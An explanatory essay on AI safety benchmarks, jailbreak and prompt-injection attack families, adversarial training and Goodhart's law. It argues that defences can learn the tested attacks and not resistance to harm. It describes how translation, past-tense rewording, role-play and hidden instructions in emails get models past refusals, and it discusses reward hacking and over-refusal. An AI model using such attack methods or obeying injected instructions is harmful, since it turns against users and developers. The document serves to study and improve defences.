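# Safety defences that learn the test attacks instead of the harm

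## Safety benchmarks, attacks and defences: the basic ideas

A safety defence is a measure meant to keep an AI model from doing harm when someone is trying to make it do so. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, the harm is usually a piece of text, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such text. Users find ways around the refusals, and developers add defences against the methods they know about. Researchers test those defences by running a fixed set of attacks and counting how many succeed.

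That count can drop almost to zero while the model can still be made to produce the harmful text in a way that the collection left out. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a current model may refuse a request that carries an elaborate, machine-optimised attack string, but comply when someone translates the request into a language with little training data or rewrites it in the past tense. The rewritten request is a normal sentence that happens to lie just outside the data the developers trained on, so nobody has to outwit the defence.

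### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack families

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state it as a search problem. Given a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\mathrm{True},$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's answer to the prompt and $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ is some procedure for deciding whether the answer fulfils the goal. The definition puts no restriction on $P$. It can be a story or a page of gibberish, in any language and of any length, so no list of prompts will ever exhaust the candidates.

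An attacker usually starts with a plain request that the model would refuse, and transforms it. *SoK* (2026), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues, models a jailbreak as $P_{\mathrm{j}}=\mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}})$, where $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the plain request and $\mathcal{T}$ is the transformation. The judge compares the model's answer with $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$, because the transformed version may no longer look like a request for anything in particular.

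As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to bake a sponge cake. The plain request is "How do I bake a sponge cake?" A transformation changes how the user asks but still seeks the same instructions. The user could ask in Welsh, request a scene in which a retired baker teaches her grandson to make the cake, start a chat about eggs and flour and work towards the recipe over ten turns, or append a string of odd characters that a program has tuned until the model answers. Each method belongs to a different attack family, a group of attacks that alter the input in the same way.

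The number of attack families depends on who is classifying them. Xu and colleagues list seven types, including searches that exploit a model's output probabilities or gradients, small edits to spacing and word order, prompts written by a second LLM, conversations over many turns, and tricks that rely on a particular weakness such as poor handling of some languages. They classify borderline attacks by their dominant mechanism, and many attacks are borderline. For example, a second LLM can produce role-play on one run and persuasion on the next. Classification matters when a defence is tested on a held-out family, which is an attack family that developers use only for testing and keep entirely out of the defence's training and tuning. If the families overlap, the held-out one may not be entirely new to the defence.

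In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker is a third party who hides an instruction in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a hotel listing. The instruction diverts the model from the user's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that this works because an LLM receives both instructions and data as text, with no formal way to tell them apart. They call this the indirect form. In the direct form, which overlaps with jailbreaking, a user's own input overrides the developer's instructions. Injections matter most for agents, which are LLMs with access to tools that can send mail or move money, because an injected instruction can make an agent take harmful actions.

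### What a safety benchmark contains

A safety benchmark needs a list of harmful requests, attack methods to apply to them, and a judge that scores the model's responses. The well-known public benchmarks use quite different requests, attacks and judges.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has the longest list of the three benchmarks described here. It contains 510 "behaviours", or things a model should refuse to do, across seven subject areas that include cybercrime, misinformation and chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are contextual, meaning that the request refers to an accompanying passage of background material. A search engine is nearly useless for answering contextual requests, so they come closer to measuring harm that the model itself would add. The team also removed or reworded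 requests that many people might make for good reasons. In each run, an attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, the model under test answers them, and the judge marks each answer. The initial comparison covered 18 attack methods, from optimised strings to jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for iterative safety training because it combines tests with automated attacks and a method of training against them. This combination is convenient, but it also makes it easy to train a defence on the same attacks that will later be used to test it. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 behaviours as a test set and forbade developers to tune on them or on anything with the same meaning, but this rule covers requests and doesn't reserve any family of attacks for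 testing. A developer can follow it and still train on every kind of alteration in the test. Mazeika and colleagues caution that training on a limited set of attacks and hoping for generalisation may not be enough.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Its distinctive feature is a public archive of attack prompts, stored with the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, which Chao and colleagues expect to serve as training data for defences. Anyone can replay the archived prompts against a newly defended model. Such a replay is a static evaluation, which tests a model with a fixed list of attacks or a generic attack method. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst case. A proper test requires adaptive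 attacks, which the attacker chooses or optimises against the particular defence.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals for them. Pairing every task with every goal within each environment gives 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations above 900. The injected text is placed where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.

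AgentDojo uses a short program, not an LLM, to score each run. After the agent has finished, the program inspects the simulated world and checks, for example, whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues had good reason to avoid an LLM judge, since an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the same kind of check, determining success from the final state and the log of tool calls.

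### How researchers count successes

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the harmful output. Lower is better for the defence. For a single behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ and a model $f$, Mazeika and colleagues write

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test cases that the attack produced for $y$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer to $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens (the word fragments an LLM reads and writes). The judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all behaviours gives the headline figure.

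Results depend heavily on the judge, $c$. The HarmBench judge, an LLM that Mazeika and colleagues trained, counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong, so a malicious program that doesn't run counts as much as one that does. They chose this standard to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. For copyright they used a stricter check, which requires the protected text itself to appear. Chao and colleagues chose the JailbreakBench judge by testing six candidates on 200 jailbreak prompts and answers labelled by three experts, plus 100 benign examples. They selected Meta's Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the reference labels about nine times in ten. To guard against overfitting, entrants to JailbreakBench may not use that judge when building an attack or a defence.

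The answer length $T$ also affects ASR, since a longer answer gives the model more room to reach forbidden content or to back away from it. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 tokens and JailbreakBench uses 150 by default, so their ASRs are not directly comparable.

When a test uses several attacks, it is also useful to report the best-of-all ASR, the share of harmful requests broken by at least one of them. Suppose there are ten requests. If translation breaks the first two and role-play breaks the next two, each attack has an ASR of 20%, but the best-of-all ASR is 40%. If both attacks broke the same two requests, it would be 20%. Debenedetti and colleagues report a measure of this kind to represent an attacker who picks whichever attack works best on each case. For someone worried about misuse, this is usually more relevant than the ASR of a single attack, though it covers only the attacks tested.

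Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 81% of them as testing only risks that the designers had defined beforehand. They also found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. They argue that such a score measures resistance to specific prompts, but people report it as safety in general. The score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about, and by Goodhart's law a proxy tends to become a less reliable measure once people work to improve it.

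### Where a defence can sit

The easiest place to add a defence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The developer can add a sentence or two telling the model to decline dangerous requests. This does not change the model itself, which receives the instruction in the same stream of text as the user's messages.

A developer can defend a model by training it, adjusting its internal parameters until refusal becomes part of its ordinary behaviour. One way is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xu and colleagues note that every model needs its own expensive round of training, but that the defence then adds little to the cost of running it.

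A guard classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Developers can add one to almost any LLM without changing the LLM itself. A guard that checks prompts has to detect harmful requests that the attacker may have disguised. A guard that checks answers can examine the harmful text directly, though Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model can evade it by encoding the answer. Xu and colleagues also list defences that fall between training and output filtering, which intervene while the model is choosing its next token.

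Some defences restrict what the system can do, so they don't need to recognise an attack. In AgentDojo's "tool filter", the LLM reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need before it sees any untrusted data. If the job is to summarise emails, it keeps the tool for reading mail and gives up the one for sending it. A hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger then fails because the LLM has no tool for sending mail. The other defences all refuse or block in response to something in the text, so they can all come to depend on the wrong feature of it. The tool filter doesn't help when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues report for 17% of their test cases.

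### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In adversarial training a developer alters inputs so as to make the model fail and then trains the model to behave correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, working with image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, wrote the idea as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

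In the formula, the input $x$ is a picture, represented as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker may add to the picture any alteration $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which in this work contains changes of at most a small fixed amount to each pixel. The inner step, $\max$, searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the alteration that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer step, $\min$, adjusts $\theta$ to lower this average.

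Training alternates between the two. With $\theta$ fixed, a program computes the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the picture raises the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction and moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside. It repeats these steps several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). The altered pictures then become the training data for that round.

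The formulation is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the worst-case loss is close to zero on every input, no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. But the guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$. For example, turning a picture by a few degrees can change many pixels by more than the limit. The guarantee also assumes that the inner search found the worst alteration, because a weak search can produce a small loss too.

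This scheme needs some changes for language models. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so some methods search by swapping tokens, while Hu and colleagues add $\delta$ to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. The goal is also different, because an image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly, whereas an LLM should avoid the harmful answer whatever the prompt. So $y$ now stands for a harmful response, and training makes that response less likely and a refusal more likely.

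Hu and colleagues then separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Write $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the result of the inner search, $q$ for the true distribution of prompts and responses, and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ for the finite collection a developer actually has:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

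The developer wants the population risk to be small but can minimise only the empirical risk. If the training set has no past-tense requests, even a very thorough search near the present-tense ones may never find the failure on past-tense requests. The coverage gap is the part of a defence's true failure rate that comes from attacks its training data did not represent. Searching more thoroughly around the training examples does not by itself close this gap.

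### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal is a milder and more common version of this problem, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call it "exaggerated safety" in *XSTest* and wrote 250 safe prompts to test for it, 25 of each of ten types. All of them use the vocabulary of unsafe requests. Some use double meanings or figures of speech, like a question about making one's wife explode with laughter. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target (gutting a fish) or describe a violent act in a harmless setting (building a weapon in Minecraft). The rest are requests for definitions, questions about historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination, and questions about the private details of public figures and fictional characters.

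Human readers sort the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An answer counts as partial refusal if, for example, the model declines to help anyone "kill time" at an airport but then suggests ways to pass it. Because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe ones by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. Comparing answers to the two sets shows whether a model's refusals depend on the meaning of a request or on its vocabulary. The unsafe prompts are plain one-sentence questions without jailbreaks, and Röttger and colleagues do not present them as a full test of safety.

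JailbreakBench's 100 harmless partner requests provide a similar but cruder check. Chao and colleagues flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of them. This limit is generous, since a defence could refuse 89 of the requests and stay on the leaderboard without being flagged.

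## Why a low attack success rate can stop tracking harm

Nobody can directly measure how hard it is to get harm out of a model, but ASR on a benchmark is a useful stand-in because the two are usually correlated. Goodhart's law describes how such a correlation can break down once people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes it from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, while *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Strathern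 a year later.

### Four ways for the link to break

Neither wording explains why a metric stops tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism. It imagines a "regulator" who wants some goal but can act only on a metric that stands in for it. For a safety benchmark, the regulator is a developer, the goal is resistance to harmful use, and the metric is the attack success rate.

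Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects both the goal and some error, so picking the best score also tends to select a favourable error. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, all with a true ASR of 10%, and tests each on 100 requests. By chance alone, the best of the twenty will show an ASR of about 5% on average, even if nobody cheats and the requests are a fair sample. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because one can estimate the noise and make the winning score less favourable to correct for it.

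Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which its link to the goal was observed. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Suppose a group of models has attack success rates (ASRs) between 20% and 60% against optimised suffixes on a safety benchmark. Within this group, a lower ASR may well go with more general caution, because more safety training of every kind produces both. But a model at 1% may have learned to refuse anything that ends in gibberish, and its ASR would then be a poor guide to how it handles role-play or translation attacks. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

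A developer can run into either problem just by choosing among finished models, but causal Goodhart requires the developer to change something that moves the metric and not the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters test scores, which teaches the pupils nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned scoring model, gives an example closer to LLMs. If informative answers tend to be long, the scoring model may come to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Something similar might happen on a safety benchmark, where refusals often open with an apology and a careless judge may treat the apology as the refusal. A developer could then lower the ASR by training the model to apologise first, even if it goes on to give the harmful answer.

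Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. An attacker who reads a public benchmark can see which attack families it contains and use a different one. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more others will corrupt it. A vendor whose sales depend on a leaderboard has a different motive, because the metric itself has become an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as the cobra effect, named after a story they treat as possibly untrue, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

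Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call the four labels "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. If a defence has an ASR of 1% on a benchmark and 60% in use, it may have scored well by luck, it may have learned a cue, or its attackers may have changed their methods. The remedy depends on the cause, since retesting on fresh requests exposes luck but does nothing about an attacker who switches to another family of attacks. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because if a benchmark's only fault is modest random noise, a better score is still evidence of a better defence.

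### The measure as goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the law precise with one equation, which Majka and El-Mhamdi also use:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. For a defence, let $M$ be the share of benchmark attacks that fail and $G$ the share of all attacks that would fail, so higher is better for both. Optimising means keeping only the candidates whose $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, then raising $m$. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes for $\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]$, the average $G$ among the remaining candidates.

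| Outcome | Correlation of $M$ and $G$ among the remaining candidates | Average $G$ as $m$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

A candidate can get a very high $M$ from a high $G$ or from a high $\xi$. Which is more likely depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how often each produces extreme values. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values far from the average almost never occur, while a power law has a heavy tail and occasionally produces a huge value.

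If $G$ and $\xi$ are both normal, optimisation works. Write $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ for their variances and $c$ for their covariance. As long as $\sigma_G^2>\sigma_\xi^2$, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for large $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2c}\;m.$$

If the goal and the discrepancy have zero covariance and the goal has four times the variance, the fraction is 0.8, so the goal accounts for four fifths of any rise in the threshold. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ still fades to zero among the top scorers, as it does for any covariance, but this case is benign because the goal keeps rising.

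The result changes when the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a discrepancy independent of it. When the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stalls. When it follows a power law, the goal improves and then drops sharply to the value one would get by choosing a candidate at random. At that point the threshold is so high that only candidates with an enormous $\xi$ can clear it, and bad candidates are as likely to have one as good candidates. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with such discrepancies. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it may be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This problem doesn't arise if the goal has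 the heavier tail, because the extreme scores then come mostly from good candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong Goodhart when measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi keep the word for something worse, in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and their example of it depends on a link between $\xi$ and $G$. They give the goal an exponential distribution and let large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is small, so that the discrepancy follows a power law with exponent $\beta$ and scale $\eta$. Then for large $m$

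$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\approx\;\Big(\frac{\eta}{m}\Big)^{\beta-1}.$$

Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by four when $\beta$ is 3 and by eight when $\beta$ is 4. A larger $\beta$ means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail worsens the outcome here, whereas it improves it when $\xi$ and $G$ are independent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in the worst case, the average value of the goal can fall without limit as the measure rises, even when the discrepancy between the two averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. Someone who checked only the measure's average error and spread would find nothing wrong with it. They also ran a toy simulation of a recommendation system, in which the measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes what a user wants next. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The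 candidate with the best measured score reached 986 on the true goal, while the best available was 56,539. They present this as a sign that the risk can't be ruled out, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

None of these limits applies literally to ASR, because ASR can't go below zero and so the threshold can't be raised forever. But we can still ask whether a nearly perfect score is more likely to come from real resistance or from discrepancy. I expect safety defences to be closer to the dependent case, because a defence that relies on a surface cue can score very well on the benchmark but have very little resistance to other attacks.

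### When more optimisation makes things worse

The equation shows that a goal can rise and then fall as people optimise its proxy. Measuring how often this happens requires settings in which the true goal is known. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many such settings from small simulated worlds, such as grids to cross and cliffs to avoid. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn a numerical reward, usually a proxy for what its designers want. For each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true goal, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at varying distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward.

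The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points. That is common enough to worry about, though about four fifths of the experiments showed no such drop.

They explain this geometrically, representing each way the program could behave as a point inside a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the proxy's direction and the true one are less than 90 degrees apart, training improves both rewards at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it, which still increases the proxy reward but may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each further face, and each change may start a decline in the true reward, so a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues. It is less likely when the proxy is close to the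 true goal.

One remedy is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably prevents the decline if one knows an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is too low. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. To stop safety training this way, a developer would need to know, before deployment, a similar limit on how far benchmark ASR can differ from real resistance.

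Language models show a similar curve. Karwowski and colleagues summarise *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as finding that the decline was less pronounced when the learned scoring model was larger or had more training data. According to that paper, its experiments were not expected to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate their own scoring. The paper also advises caution in extrapolating from its results.

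### Two sources of hidden risk

In adversarial training, the discrepancy has two sources that one can write down separately. The starting point is the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between population risk and the empirical risk on the training set. Let $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$ be the highest loss that any allowed alteration could cause, and let $\hat\ell$ be the highest loss that the developer's search actually finds. A search can miss the worst alteration but can't exceed it, so $\hat\ell\le\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$. What the developer observes is the average of $\hat\ell$ over the training set, $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$. Adding and subtracting the empirical risk gives

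$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}=\widehat{\mathcal{R}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}\big)}_{\text{weak inner search}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}\big)}_{\text{poor coverage}}.$$

The search term is never negative, so a weak search always makes the defence look stronger than it is, as happened with a number of image classifiers. The coverage term can in principle have either sign. It is positive when the model does worse on the prompts missing from the training set.

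The coverage term breaks down further. Suppose that a share $w$ of real attacks belongs to families with no training examples. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{new}}$ be the risk on those families and $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{old}}$ the risk on the rest. If the training set represents the rest well, then $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}\approx\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{old}}$, and

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}\approx(1-w)\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{old}}+w\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{new}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{old}}=w\,\big(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{new}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{old}}\big).$$

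The error therefore depends on how common the missing families are and how much worse the defence does on them. The strength of the search doesn't appear in the formula.

Hu and colleagues propose to shrink the coverage error by training on prompts from a generator that imitates the true distribution. Suppose the loss never exceeds a constant $C$, and the generator's prompts for a given harmful response differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Then the risk measured on generated prompts is within $2C\varepsilon$ of the population risk. This explains why a better generator should help, but it can't be used to certify a particular defence, because nobody has the true distribution of prompts needed to measure $\varepsilon$.

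### An example with ten attack families

An invented example shows how much the coverage error can matter. Suppose there are ten attack families, all equally common. Defence A's training covered six of them, and it has an ASR of 2% on each of those six and 80% on each of the other four. Defence B has an ASR of 15% on all ten. A benchmark contains only the six families from A's training.

| How one compares them | Defence A | Defence B |
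|---|---:|---:|
| Average over the benchmark's six families | 2% | 15% |
| Average over all ten families | 33.2% | 15% |
| Attacker's best single family | 80% | 15% |
| One independent attempt from each of the ten | 99.9% | 80.3% |

Anyone who goes by the benchmark will choose A, but B does better in every other row. A's average over all ten families is $(6\times 2\%+4\times 80\%)/10=33.2\%$. The four families that A's training left out account for 40% of attacks, so the coverage error is $0.4\times(80-2)=31.2$ percentage points. In terms of $M=G+\xi$, A has a measured resistance of 98% and a true resistance of 66.8%, so its discrepancy is the same 31.2 points. B's measured and true resistance are both 85%, so it has no discrepancy.

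The last row assumes that a persistent attacker tries each family once on the same request and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A withstands all ten with probability $0.98^6\times0.20^4\approx0.0014$, so it fails 99.9% of the time. B withstands them with probability $0.85^{10}\approx0.197$, so it is the better defence but still fails 80.3% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If every attack family succeeded on the same requests, B's best-of-all ASR would be only 15%, and if each succeeded on different ones, it could reach 100%. A's would be between 80% and 100%. Ulurmak and Kurban make the same point about repeated attempts. Near-copies of one prompt, independently sampled variations and attacks that adapt to earlier answers produce different totals, so testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and report the full protocol.

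The gap between A's scores is plausible. One adversarially trained model in Hu and colleagues' tests had an ASR of 4% against optimised suffixes and 88% against prompts sampled from another kind of language model.

### Is this only overfitting?

A sceptic could say that A overfitted its training data, that the remedy is more varied data, and that Goodhart's law adds only a name. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would partly agree, since they treat overfitting as an instance of the law. The training loss is the measure, performance on new data is the goal, and reducing the loss too far can hurt that performance.

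The usual test for overfitting would not catch A, however. That test checks whether performance drops on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. If the developer held out a thousand new prompts from the six training families, A would still have an ASR of 2%, because it has learned those families well enough to handle new prompts from them. The problem is the four families missing from both the training data and the test, so it is better described as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it receives in use. The sceptic can fairly reply that this also has a standard name. If the mixture of attacks is fixed, the sceptic is right, and the coverage formula expresses everything that matters.

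Attackers don't keep the mixture fixed. If a share $w$ of attacks comes from the four untrained families, A's average ASR is $2\%+78\%\times w$, so A is better than B, with its 15%, only while $w$ is below one sixth. This might be true on the day of release. But attackers who find that A blocks the six familiar methods will move to the other four, and $w$ will rise towards 1. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's notation, a fixed test $T$ measures performance on data drawn from $T$, whereas performance in use depends on data drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\omega)$, a distribution that changes with the deployed system $\omega$. They have in mind recommendation systems that change their users' tastes, but the notation also fits a defence that changes its attackers' methods. Under ordinary distribution shift, a developer could in principle collect data from the new distribution and retrain once, but here retraining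 changes the distribution again.

Choosing defences by their scores causes problems even without an opponent. Suppose 5% of a developer's large pool of candidate defences resemble A and 95% resemble B. The developer draws some at random, runs the six-family benchmark on each, and keeps the one with the lowest ASR. If the draw contains even one defence like A, the developer will keep a defence like A.

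| Candidates tested | Chance of choosing a defence like A | Expected benchmark ASR of the winner | Expected ASR over all ten families |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 14.4% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.1% | 33.1% |

As the developer tests more candidates, the benchmark result improves but the true failure rate doubles. This happens because a larger search is more likely to find the rare defences whose scores are misleading, not because any candidate got worse or any attacker responded to the defences. Developers run a similar search whenever they compare training settings and keep the one with the best safety score.

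Training towards a score can also create defences like A. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from the economics of employment contracts, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer can't measure. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designers really want. The evaluation adds weight only to the $K$ covered dimensions, so the others get at most the ideal amount of effort, and usually less. If each attack family is a dimension of quality, the model predicts that the system will neglect the families missing from the benchmark.

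Wang and Huang call this outcome inevitable, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that effort on one dimension does nothing for any other. That assumption can fail in safety training. A model that learns to recognise a harmful request under one disguise may recognise it under another, so training on six families may also protect against some of the remaining four. How much protection carries over has to be measured, which can't be done with the benchmark that guided the training.

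## Image classifiers: what adversarial training did and did not teach them

Researchers trained image classifiers against attacks for years before chatbots needed similar training, and their results show the two sources of hidden risk separately. Several early defences failed because the search for attacks during training was too weak and stopped finding mistakes that the model still made. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger search, which made models more robust to small pixel changes, and that robustness held up in later tests. It did not extend reliably to other kinds of alteration.

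Papers in this field report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after an attack has altered them. This is roughly the reverse of ASR, except that pictures the model mislabelled before any attack also count as failures. Most experiments use one of three public collections: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Usually the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

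### The one-step attack and label leaking

PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so a ten-step search makes training roughly ten times as slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

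The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, brighter or darker, and the attack moves every pixel that way by the full permitted amount. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the worst possible alteration, because moving each pixel as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss would raise the total as much as possible. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that neural networks were close enough to linear for the attack to work, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures.

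The shortcut is less reliable during training because training changes the loss it depends on. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a large ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-altered pictures. The finished model correctly labelled 76.6% of ordinary test pictures but 88.7% of those that FGSM had altered by up to eight brightness steps, so FGSM was not finding the worst case.

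They called this label leaking. The FGSM formula contains the correct label $y$, so the alteration depends on that label. As an exaggerated example, suppose the attack always added faint stripes to cats and faint dots to dogs. A model could then classify every attacked picture correctly from these surface cues, without learning anything about animals.
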